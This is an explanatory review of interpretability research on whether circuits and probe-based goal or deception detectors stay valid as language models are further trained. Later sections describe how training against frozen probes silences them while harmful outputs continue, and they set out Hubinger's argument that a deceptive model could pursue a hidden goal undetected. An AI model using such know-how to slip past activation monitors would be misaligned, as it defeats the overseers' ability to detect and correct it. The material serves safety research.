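### Bracket matching in a billion-weight model

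In a later study, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) followed individual components through all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers. They were mainly interested in a mathematical measure of how tightly training constrains each component, and they checked it using a well-understood circuit, the one for closing brackets. After "( [", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]".

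With four types of bracket, the finished model's top prediction is the right closing bracket about 60% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are also allowed. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the right one first in 86% of cases.

Ji and colleagues assigned 26 of the 144 components to five steps, in which the model encodes the current bracket, updates a record of which brackets are open, reads the type of the most recent open bracket, selects the matching closing bracket, and makes its prediction. When they removed the directions that hold the record of open brackets from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 58% to 63%.

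The contributions of individual heads changed considerably during training. The table shows how much deleting each of three heads in layer 7, one at a time, reduced the logit difference between the right closing bracket and a wrong one. The test strings had two types of bracket. A negative number means the model did better without the head.

| Deleted head | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
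|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 4 (L7H4) | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Head 5 (L7H5) | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Head 2 (L7H2) | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only head 4 helped at first, and only head 2 helped at the end. The shift was uneven, since head 4 became harmful, then helpful, then harmful again. In the finished model, all three heads are in the group that reads the type of the most recent open bracket. But deleting a head shows only whether it contributes, so these results do not prove that each head was reading the bracket type when it mattered most.

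The circuit also became smaller. Ji and colleagues deleted all components and restored them one by one until the model recovered 80% of its logit difference. This took 24 components at step 1,000, 22 at step 4,000, 16 at step 16,000, 17 at step 32,000 and 13 at step 143,000. The networks that Merrill and colleagues trained on sparse parity also ended up with much smaller circuits, but in those networks a general solution had displaced a memorized one. In the language model, the same algorithm may instead have become concentrated in fewer components. The sizes are also hard to compare because the model improved over training and each search aimed for 80% of the logit difference at that checkpoint.

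In this study, behavior came closest to staying constant when the eight first-layer heads were tested on strings with four types of bracket. The logit difference was 3.55 at step 32,000 and 3.54 at the end of training, but the heads' contributions were quite different at those two points.

| Training step | Fall when all eight heads are deleted together | Sum of the falls when each is deleted alone |
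|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, removing almost any one of these heads had little effect on the model, presumably because the others compensated. By the end of training, much more of the group's effect could be traced to individual heads. The computation had shifted within the model, but its average score was the same at both points.

However, accuracy fluctuated between the two checkpoints, so behavior was not constant. The score also compares the right bracket with only one wrong one. Ji and colleagues validated their five-step algorithm on the finished model but did not repeat those tests at step 32,000. The result therefore shows that the way components share the work changed, but not whether the algorithm also changed.

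### Do separately trained models share heads?

Comparing models trained from different random starting points is another way to see how much the arrangement of heads can vary.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 50 copies of each of many small language models with two to eight layers, and five copies of each version of a twelve-layer model. For each attention head in one copy, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. They compared the heads' attention patterns on the same prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, and averaged the best match's score over all the other copies.

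In one eight-layer model, heads in the first layer matched almost perfectly, while those in the fifth averaged only about 0.70. Heads in the middle layers generally matched least well. In the deeper layers, heads without a good match tended to be more important than the others in their layer, so researchers cannot dismiss them as noise. Longer prompts made the matches worse, but training with AdamW, which applies weight decay, improved them considerably.

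An attention pattern shows where a head reads from but not what it does with the information, so two heads with identical patterns could have different functions. A computation could also be present in both copies but divided differently among heads.

The answer also depends on what counts as the same head. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes several criteria, including a component's function, its position in the network, when it forms during training, and its connections to other components. He tested some of these criteria on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes. Such heads appeared at around step 1,000 in every run, but their positions varied more than their timing. By these criteria, the name movers that Tigges and colleagues followed changed position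 but kept their function and connections.

Both comparisons suggest that a goal detector that relies on an attention head's number may fail on a retrained copy of the model, especially if the head is in a middle layer. However, neither comparison tracks one mechanism replacing another within a single model.

### Does fine-tuning build new circuits?

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific dataset. The evidence so far suggests that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits, though it also creates some new ones.

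*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied entity tracking, such as remembering which object is in which box, in Llama-7B and in models fine-tuned from it, which were better at the task. The paper tested whether the attention heads that formed the circuit in Llama-7B could also do the task in the fine-tuned models. They did well without adjustment, while random sets of heads of the same size got almost nothing right. But in two of the fine-tuned models, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, the original circuit did not match the full model's performance until the researchers added more components.

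This resembles what Bhaskar and colleagues found in BERT, which also kept its early heads and added others. The result is evidence against complete replacement, since the original heads could still produce most of the behavior, but it leaves open whether each head did exactly what it had done before.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) searched for circuits before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it. On most tasks, the circuits it found reproduced over 80% of the model's performance at every stage; for addition and subtraction, the figure before fine-tuning was 77.5%. A compact circuit therefore existed at each checkpoint, but because each search started afresh, the scores alone do not show whether it was the same one.

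Performance changed in both studies, as it usually should when a developer fine-tunes a model, so neither shows whether fine-tuning can replace a circuit without changing the model's answers.

### Reports of grokking in pretraining

Some researchers have looked for grokking itself in pretraining. In the largest such study, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) analyzed ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training passage as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. Performance on mathematics, programming and other benchmarks often began to improve only after the loss on related passages had leveled off.

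One reason to doubt that this is grokking is that pretraining covers the text roughly once, so a model can have a low loss on a passage it has not yet seen, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A low loss is therefore not a sign of memorization here, although it is in grokking.

Their sharpest curves also depend on how they grouped the benchmark questions. Each group contains questions that the model began to answer consistently correctly at the same checkpoint, so accuracy within the group has to jump at that checkpoint, whatever happened inside the model. They also fine-tuned every checkpoint lightly before testing it, so that it could follow instructions. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that this makes it unclear whether the delay comes from pretraining alone.

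OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model: each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Li and colleagues recorded which experts were most active in each layer for each passage, then counted how many changes would turn one passage's sequence of experts into another's. After the loss on these passages had leveled off, their sequences became more alike. The effect was strongest in the early layers, and the last layer showed the opposite trend.

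So the model kept reorganizing how it processed passages on which its loss was nearly constant. Its behavior was unchanged only in a weak sense, since this was measured by loss alone and on selected training passages. The meaning of the reorganization is also unclear, because we know which experts handle a passage but not what they compute. Similarity between sequences correlated strongly with benchmark performance, but with ten checkpoints at most, any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

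Muckatira and colleagues ran a study closer to the original experiments. They trained models with 35 to 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and tested their grammar with pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". They treated a pair as training data if the decisive phrase from either sentence appeared word for word in the training text, and as test data otherwise. On five grammatical patterns, the model with 60 million weights, trained three times, reached 80% accuracy on the training pairs before the test pairs, usually 100 to 900 steps earlier. Delays this large were rare between randomly chosen groups of the same sizes.

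The delay is real, but word frequency may explain it. Phrases that occur in the training text probably consist of more common words, so a model may handle them correctly sooner even if it has not seen the exact phrase. The random groups do not control for this. The researchers also counted a phrase as seen if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had learned to get that pair right. Unlike in grokking, the training loss fell smoothly throughout.

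Attention to the relevant earlier word increased in a few heads around the time the model generalized, but Muckatira and colleagues did not test whether one circuit had replaced another. They also cite Lv and colleagues, who argue that language models learn to copy text in a way similar to grokking, as induction heads form. However, the appearance of induction heads does not show that they replaced an older circuit.

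None of these studies of language models shows one algorithm fully replacing another while behavior stays constant. Tigges and colleagues tested for this most directly, and the algorithm they followed stayed in place. In the bracket study and in OLMoE, the internals changed while scores on some inputs stayed fairly steady, but nobody identified the algorithm before and after. The clearest replacement of one strategy by another is still the one Singh and colleagues produced in a two-layer transformer, and even there a test with swapped labels revealed the change.

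## How well do goal detectors survive further training?

In the Pythia models, attention heads took on and lost roles while scores on the affected tasks stayed roughly level. A tool that detects a goal from a model's internals could therefore be right at one checkpoint and wrong at the next. Researchers have tested this mainly by training a probe on one version of a model and applying it unchanged to a later version (a frozen probe). Often they also train a new probe on the later version (a refitted probe) to see whether the property is still readable there. The results range from almost no loss to complete failure.

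### What a goal detector reads

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, imagines an ideal goal detector that could determine whether a model cares about gold coins. Deception probes, which use a model's activations to detect whether it is being deceptive, are among the nearest real examples. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, cite one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that separated deceptive responses from control responses with an AUC above 0.998. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But with its threshold set to flag only 1% of the control responses, the probe missed 4% of the deceptive ones on one dataset.

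Even this probe detects only deceptive behavior, which could serve many different goals. Most probes that researchers have tracked through further training are even less closely related to goals. They detect things such as harmful requests or personal information in a prompt, or predict whether the model will answer correctly. These studies measure how stable a model's encodings are, but their results apply to goals only by analogy.

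A linear probe computes a score *s* = **w** · **h** + *b*, where **h** is the list of activations at one point in the network, **w** is the probe's direction and *b* is a constant. How the probe fails depends on what further training of the network changes.

If the property stays in the activations but its direction turns by an angle θ, the difference between the frozen probe's average scores on positive and negative examples shrinks to cos θ times its original size. If that difference was originally three standard deviations of the scores within each group, and the spread is the same in every direction, the probe's AUC is now Φ(3 cos θ / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

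| Angle of rotation | 0° | 30° | 60° | 80° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the frozen probe | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| AUC of a refitted probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The direction that represents a property can turn by 30° while hardly affecting a frozen probe. After a 90° turn the frozen probe is useless, even though a newly trained probe could read the property as well as before.

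Replacing one component with another may not affect a probe. In a transformer, every attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to a shared list of numbers at each token, and most probes read this list after a chosen layer. If one head takes over from another and writes the same information in the same direction before that layer, the probe keeps working, unlike a detector tied to the first head.

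A change of algorithm is harder to notice, because a probe may keep detecting the old goal after the model has stopped acting on it. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) showed that an accurate probe can disagree with a model's output. Their prompts paired several names with one-word tasks, added distracting text and then asked for the task of one name. In the fully trained Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, a probe identified the right task on 95% of the prompts that the model got wrong, compared with 17% for guessing among the listed tasks. This doesn't show where the computation fails, because the model's logits may contain the same information without ranking the right answer first.

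### Routine updates to a finished model

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the broadest test of frozen probes. Duan trained linear probes to detect four properties of a prompt in two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes read the activations at the prompt's last token, at six layers. Duan then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. This gave 2,520 comparisons, one for each combination of model, property, update, layer and probe.

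Some of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. The others were forms of fine-tuning with LoRA. This method leaves the original weight matrix *W* as it is and trains two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Duan used 16 columns in *B* and 16 rows in *A*, so a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights needs about 131,000 new numbers instead of 16.8 million. A developer can keep the two matrices separate or add their product to the stored weights. QLoRA trains the same kind of update for a quantized model. Duan trained separate LoRA updates for general instruction-following, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal information from text, but used QLoRA only for the refusal training.

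| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (all types) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Separate and merged LoRA are mathematically the same update, and they caused almost exactly the same failures. The damage therefore comes from the new weights, not from how a developer runs the model. Several comparisons share the same model, prompts and update, so there are far fewer than 2,520 independent tests. Still, the gap between quantization and fine-tuning appeared in both models.

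Quantization is designed to preserve a model's outputs, while fine-tuning is meant to change some of them. Duan did not hold behavior constant on any set of inputs, so we cannot infer from the results how often a probe would fail if the model's answers stayed the same.

The probes also differed greatly in how well they survived.

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before the update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more |
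|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones that sound similar | 0.99 | −0.005 | 7.9% |

Duan calls the last of these the refusal probe and takes its stability as a sign that developers can retrain a behavior without making the matching probe obsolete. However, the probe's training examples differ in whether the request is unsafe, so the probe may detect the model's representation of danger, which can stay the same while fine-tuning changes how the model responds. Similarly, a goal detector trained on situations in which a goal is relevant might detect the situation and miss a change in the goal.

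Duan suggests that training easily displaces personal information because such specific details lie along directions in which activations vary little. Some of the fine-tuning also directly changed how the models handle personal information, which may be another reason. Both explanations are untested.

In a smaller check with 12 comparisons, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. A goal detector would probably have to read activations while the model is acting, so the results for prompts may overstate how well it would survive further training.

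Duan could partly predict the failures before testing the updated model. A predictor that used properties of the original probe, its activations and the planned update ranked the changes in AUC with a correlation of 0.72, even for types of update it was not trained on. Simple averages from the other updates reached 0.58. For a model it was not trained on, the predictor was only slightly better than the averages, so it can help decide which probes to test first but cannot replace testing them.

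### When the model itself keeps training

Probes can fail much more completely during ordinary training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes for specific content in a small model's input fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Probes also scored at chance when moved between models trained from different random seeds.

Ravulapalli and Chadha studied public checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-3 from 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The model was rewarded for correct code. They again used a probe to read which task belonged to which name, a skill the rewards did not target.

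| Probe | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 86.4% | 71.4% | 15.0 points |
| Refitted at each checkpoint | 86.4% | 79.2% | 7.2 points |

Refitting recovered about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing that half to movement of the encoding and the rest to lost information, because a refitted probe can also lose accuracy when the same information becomes harder to read with a linear classifier. The model's own accuracy on prompts with ten names fell from 59% to 51% over the same training run, so its behavior on this task also changed. In a separate analysis of the run, refitted probes showed no clear trend.

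Shire and Kim describe a related study of frozen probes across several stages of fine-tuning in OLMo-3 and Qwen3 models. Most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes had appeared by the end of the first stage, in which the models learned from example answers, before any reinforcement learning.

Some probes lose little performance as training continues. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, built a probe that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, using a small transformer that reads activations from every layer. When trained on OLMo-3 after 200,000 steps of pretraining, the probe had an AUC of 0.764 at that point and 0.751 on the final checkpoint, more than a million steps later. A probe trained shortly before the end reached 0.778 on the final checkpoint. A similar probe for Apertus-8B fell from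 0.781 to 0.743 over more than two million steps.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between a model's activations and its success depends little on the specific weights. They contrast this with a second design, which turned the model itself into a probe through small trainable changes to its weights. The AUC of that probe fell from 0.674 to 0.568, presumably because those changes no longer suited the new weights.

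The stable probe may instead have learned to recognize difficult questions, which mostly stay difficult throughout training. In one of the paper's tests, Liu and colleagues added random noise to a checkpoint's weights. The model's average score fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe's prediction fell only from 52% to 46%, and the probe still ranked the questions almost as well as before. A probe that depended mainly on what the model could do should have predicted a much larger drop. The probe's stability is therefore weak evidence that a probe for a model's goals would last equally long.

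### The same AUC but a different alarm rate

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, but a detector in use also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed around 0 and those of harmful prompts around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is then 0.98, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 75% of the harmful ones. If further training lowers every score by 1, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the old threshold now flags only 0.04% of the harmless prompts and 37% of the harmful ones.

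Shire and Kim found a real case much like this. They trained a probe for harmful prompts on one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both to the next released version. AUC hardly changed, falling from 0.978 to 0.973. Yet the share of harmful prompts it flagged fell from 74% to 37%, and its false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous value.

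Across 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, was between the pretrained and instruction-following versions of Mistral-7B. AUC changed by less than 0.006 in each of these eleven cases, and none of the 18 probes would have counted as outdated under Duan's criteria. The increases were more common in the first half of the comparisons, which mostly compared a pretrained model with its instruction-following version. But the two halves also differed in prompt format, so the type of update may not be the reason.

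A general drop in a goal detector's scores could easily look like the disappearance of a goal, and a general rise could make the detector report the goal everywhere. Shire and Kim corrected the false-alarm rate without new labels by running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold. In their first nine comparisons, this brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The method requires examples in which the property is known to be absent. Harmless prompts are easy to find for a detector of harmful requests, but it is much less clear how to obtain activations from a model that certainly lacks a particular goal.

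### Has the encoding moved or disappeared?

When a frozen probe fails, the property may have moved to another direction or disappeared from the activations. If a refitted probe works, the property is still readable. Duan refitted probes in 42 comparisons and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

A refitted probe learns from labels, however, so it could pick up another feature that happens to match them. Label-free realignment avoids this by keeping the original probe and translating the new activations into the old format. We run the same unlabeled prompts through both versions of the model and record the activations **h**_old and **h**_new for each prompt. We then look for a matrix *A* and a list of constants **c** that make

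*A* **h**_new + **c** ≈ **h**_old

as accurate as possible on average, for example by minimizing the squared differences. For a new prompt, the frozen probe reads *A* **h**_new + **c** in place of **h**_new. The earlier example of a rotated activation space is a simple case, in which *A* is the opposite rotation and **c** is zero.

Duan tried this in 216 comparisons, of which 111 needed a repair. Realignment repaired all 111 by a lenient standard, which required recovering half of the lost AUC or bringing AUC above 0.70. Recovery was often much better than that. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Dingeto restored the original accuracy in all nine cases, including the probes that had fallen to chance.

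These recoveries are good evidence that the encoding had moved. Duan fitted each map without the labels and used the same map for all four properties at a given layer, so no map could have been tailored to one property. When Duan matched each prompt's new activations with a different prompt's old activations, the resulting maps made the probes much worse. The new activations must therefore have contained the information the old probe needed, in a form that a linear map could convert.

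Dingeto found that rotation alone accounted for about half of the drift. Explaining the rest required stretching or mixing the activations along about 16 to 64 further directions.

Dingeto also produced a case in which the information was truly lost, by training a model to bring its activations closer to a reconstruction that another network had made from a written description of them. The description left out many details, so training removed those details from the activations. Newly trained probes also lost accuracy, but the model predicted text as well as before, so its average performance did not reveal the loss.

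Other studies had more mixed results with realignment. In the study of OLMo-3 and Qwen3 cited by Shire and Kim, realignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a refitted one, but it sometimes fell well short and sometimes did worse than the unaligned frozen probe. Shire and Kim found that realignment preserved AUC but often made the false-alarm rate inaccurate. With a general linear map, the rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases in each of their three sets of updates. With a map restricted to rotations, this happened in six, four and three of the nine cases in the respective sets.

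A probe can also avoid the problem by using coordinates that change less. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors. A rotation of the whole activation space moves the prompt and the anchors together, so the angles stay the same. After each update, the developer only has to run the anchors through the new model.

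Bakker and Louizos report that probes built on these angles, using activations from all layers, held up better than standard probes after quantization, LoRA and QLoRA. The angle-based probes often worked on different models too, retaining on average at least 85% of their advantage over chance. But one probe that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem failed on GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUC of 0.52, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. The property was readable in GPT-OSS-20B, but its relation to the anchors had changed. A frozen probe's failure therefore doesn't show that a property is missing, even when the probe uses coordinates designed to be portable.

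Successful realignment also doesn't show that the mechanism stayed the same. In a network that has grokked, a map from the new activations to the old ones, fitted on the training questions, could make an old probe for the answers work again even though a different circuit now produces them. On the test questions, the old network's activations lead to wrong answers that the new network no longer computes, so the map would have to distort the new activations to match the old ones. Whether realignment hides or exposes a replacement depends on which inputs we use to fit the map and test the probe.

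This remains a thought experiment, because none of these studies followed a detector through a grokking transition. Nanda and colleagues came close, but they derived their measures from the finished generalizing circuit and then applied them to earlier stages of training. A detector built during memorization would have to start from the memorizing circuit, which they did not identify.

### Training on the detector's own output

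None of the experiments so far used the probe's output in training. The problem becomes harder if a developer does train on that output, for example by penalizing a model whenever a probe detects signs of dishonesty. Training then favors any change that lowers the probe's score, whether or not it makes the model more honest.

Hubinger calls a tool robust to training if it still gives correct answers when a model is trained against its findings. In his example, a tool detects that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers add a penalty for that finding to the training loss. If the tool is robust, the model would stop caring about gold coins, but otherwise it might keep caring about them in a way the tool cannot detect. When he wrote the post, Hubinger considered progress toward such tools "essentially nonexistent". He expected that developers would need to understand the changes gradient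 descent makes as they happen, so that they could distinguish improvements in the model from changes that exploit flaws in the tool.

A linear probe could fail because its score depends only on the part of the activations along **w**. The most direct way to lower the score is to shift the activations against **w**. The output can stay much the same if the later layers make little use of that direction or adjust to the shift.

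*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on models that comply with harmful requests. The researchers first trained probes to separate harmful from harmless responses. Then they repeatedly had the model write responses, scored its activations with the probes, and adjusted the model with LoRA to lower the scores. A penalty kept it close to the original model on harmless conversations.

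With frozen probes, the probe penalty fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful responses to many of the 100 test requests. Their harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 out of 1 for both models and every type of probe. A developer who relied on the probes alone would have believed that the models were no longer harmful. New probes could still detect harmfulness in the activations, so training had made the old probes fail without erasing the property they were meant to detect.

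By contrast, harmfulness fell substantially when the researchers updated the probes after every change to the model, and general abilities stayed close to their original level. The same method raised the honesty score of another model, Qwen3-14B, from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The honesty test measured whether the model, under pressure, contradicted beliefs it had stated elsewhere.

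The models became less harmful but didn't always behave as intended. They refused openly in at most 1% of cases. Asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other responses, especially from Mistral-7B, were garbled. The probe penalized signs of harmful text without specifying a good answer, so the models learned to avoid those signs in ways other than open refusal. The honest answers, by contrast, were coherent and usually challenged the false premise.

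After the models were trained with updated probes, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty. Their AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values for the original models. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that developers should never train on interpretability tools, because such training doesn't necessarily make a model unreadable.

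But this test covers less than a goal detector would need. The new probes learned from a fixed set of labeled responses, so they show that the model's activations still differ between harmful and harmless text. That could be true whatever the model was trying to achieve. The test examples were also of the same kind as the probes' training data.

Dingeto trained in the opposite direction, rewarding a model for keeping chosen content readable. The reward came from linear predictors trained along with the model. In Pythia with 160 million weights, this worked for up to 64 chosen words. Independent probes could tell whether a word was present with an AUC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the reward. With 512 words, the predictors' loss also fell, which alone would have suggested success, but independent probes found no improvement. Since almost all the words are absent from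 any given text, the predictors had scored well by always predicting "absent". Giving the rare positive cases more weight solved the problem.

Updated and independent probes both require labeled examples in which the property appears. Hubinger's main concern is a model that behaves well throughout training and would act on a different goal only in situations that developers can hardly simulate. Developers may therefore have no positive examples of that goal to use for refitting a probe or discovering that the old one has stopped working.

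## Could the computation behind a goal be replaced without any visible change?

An outdated probe is most dangerous if the model's goal can change without anyone noticing. Nobody has observed a network exchanging one goal for another while it behaved as before. The main reason to think it possible is an argument by analogy with grokking:

1. Two computations that pursue different goals can produce the same behavior on the training inputs.
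2. Training favors one of them, for instance because it needs smaller weights.
3. The favored computation takes longer to learn.
4. So the network relies on the other computation at first and changes over late in training, while its behavior on the training inputs stays the same.

The memorizing and generalizing circuits in modular addition fit this pattern, but neither is a goal. The argument applies to goals only if each step also holds for the computations behind them.

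### Different goals can fit the same training

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a gold coin. Langosco and colleagues used it in 2022 to study goal misgeneralization, in which a model remains competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger recounts that the coin was always at the edge of the screen during training, and that the agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

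Both goals lead to the same actions on the training levels, so a developer can't tell them apart by watching the agent there, but can by moving the coin. Hubinger also mentions that researchers who looked inside game-playing agents found a coin detector connected to the agents' actions. If an agent that runs past the coin has such a detector, a developer who finds it could wrongly conclude that the agent wants coins.

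CoinRun supports the claim that several goals can fit the same training, but it is not an example of replacement. The agent may have learned from the start to go right, and never pursued the coin.

*Ambiguous out-of-distribution generalization on an algorithmic task* (2025) examines the same ambiguity in networks small enough to test on every input. The researchers trained them only on questions to which two rules give the same answer. In a small example, each question contains two numbers chosen from 0, 1 and 2, each with a switch that is on or off. One rule always adds the two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 3. The other does the same if the first number's switch is off, but subtracts the second number instead of adding it if the switch is on. The rules agree on 24 of the 36 possible questions.

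One pair of rules in the study was defined on 120 elements, and the two rules agreed on 55% of the 14,400 questions. The researchers trained 100 networks on the questions where the rules agreed. About 4 learned one rule in full, about 6 learned the other, and about 90 learned neither, although all could answer the training questions. This case is closer to CoinRun than grokking is, because both rules are general rather than lists of stored answers, though these rules are not goals either.

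Networks can also differ internally when they score almost equally well on new data. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9 and the other learned the two groups in reverse order. Both then trained on the same sequence of images showing all ten digits.

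Mutlu compared the activations in two layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that equals 1 if two sets of activations have the same geometry. The difference score is

difference = 1 − (CKA in one layer + CKA in the other) / 2

A rotation of the whole activation space leaves CKA unchanged, so a score above zero means that more than the coordinates differ.

In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy within 10,000 shared updates, with accuracies no more than 0.2 percentage points apart. When these pairs first met this standard, their average difference score was 0.139. More training did not make the networks more alike, though Mutlu ran the longest test on only five pairs.

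| Experiment | Pairs | Shared updates | Average accuracy gap | Images on which the networks disagree | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits learned in opposite orders | 20 | 10,000 | 0.25 points | 2.7% | 0.153 |
| The same, trained for longer | 5 | 50,000 | 0.18 points | 2.9% | 0.190 |
| Upright and rotated digits in opposite orders | 5 | 10,000 | 0.11 points | 2.4% | 0.165 |

The networks were similarly accurate but did not behave identically. After 50,000 updates, each misclassified about 1.6% of the images, and two networks disagreed on 2.9%. That is close to the maximum of about 3.2%, which they would reach if they had no errors in common, and suggests that they made mostly different mistakes.

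The experiment is good evidence that the same final training can leave networks with different internals, but it compares two networks and does not follow one network through a change. Mutlu also trained without weight decay, the main pressure behind replacement in most grokking experiments, and the differences might have shrunk if it had been used. Since Mutlu gives no score for networks that differ only in their random seed, it is hard to judge how large a difference of 0.15 or 0.19 is.

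### Does training favor one goal over another?

In grokking, the memorizing circuit is at a disadvantage because it must store every training example. "Get the coin" and "go right" are both general rules, so thousands of additional levels with the coin at the edge would not increase what the network must store for either one. Dataset size therefore gives no reason to expect training to favor one over the other, and any preference has to come from the goals themselves.

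The experiments with two rules show that such preferences exist. For a smaller pair of rules with 24 elements each, the researchers trained 10,000 networks on the examples the two rules share. Of these networks, 6.5% learned the rule for rearranging four objects, 0.5% learned the other rule, and 93% learned neither. Networks that learned the more common rule tended to have lower training loss and smaller weights. They also had a lower local learning coefficient, which estimates a solution's complexity from how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss.

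This fits the circuit efficiency explanation, but the researchers could not separate the effect of small weights from that of low complexity. They also found no way to predict from the rules alone which one a network would learn. With one pair of rules, networks learned only the one in which order does not matter, which seems simpler, and with another pair they learned neither.

Hubinger makes a similar argument about goals. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training because this serves a different goal that it would pursue later. He divides a model into knowledge about the world, a planning procedure and an objective. Any successful model needs much the same knowledge and planning, so the simplest model is the one with the simplest objective. A model that shares the developers' goal has to specify that goal, which may be complicated. A deceptive model needs only a simple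 long-term objective, such as collecting gold coins, and can work out that good behavior will help achieve it. If training always ends with the simplest model that fits the data, a deceptive model could eventually replace one that shares the developers' goal.

A commenter on the talk objects that a deceptive model must also represent what the developers want, or it could not imitate good behavior. A well-intentioned model could use that same representation as its objective by referring to it, which might be no more complicated than referring to gold coins. Hubinger answers in the talk that a deceptive model can work out what training rewards each time it runs, so its weights need not contain a full description. This takes more computation, and he accepts that a preference for fast models would count against deception. He expects that preference to be weak because developers build larger models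 so that they can do more computation.

The dispute is hard to settle because simplicity can mean several things. Carlsmith writes in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* that such discussions are often too vague about what simplicity is and how training selects for it. A measured preference can also come from the data. Hubinger mentions networks that were trained on pictures in which color and shape always matched, and that consistently relied on color when the two no longer matched. Another commenter argues that the related preference for texture over shape arises because researchers usually train on small random crops of each picture, which preserve textures but cut up the shapes. With larger crops, the commenter says, networks learn to use shape. Hubinger replied that the outcome always depends on both the data and the training method's own biases.

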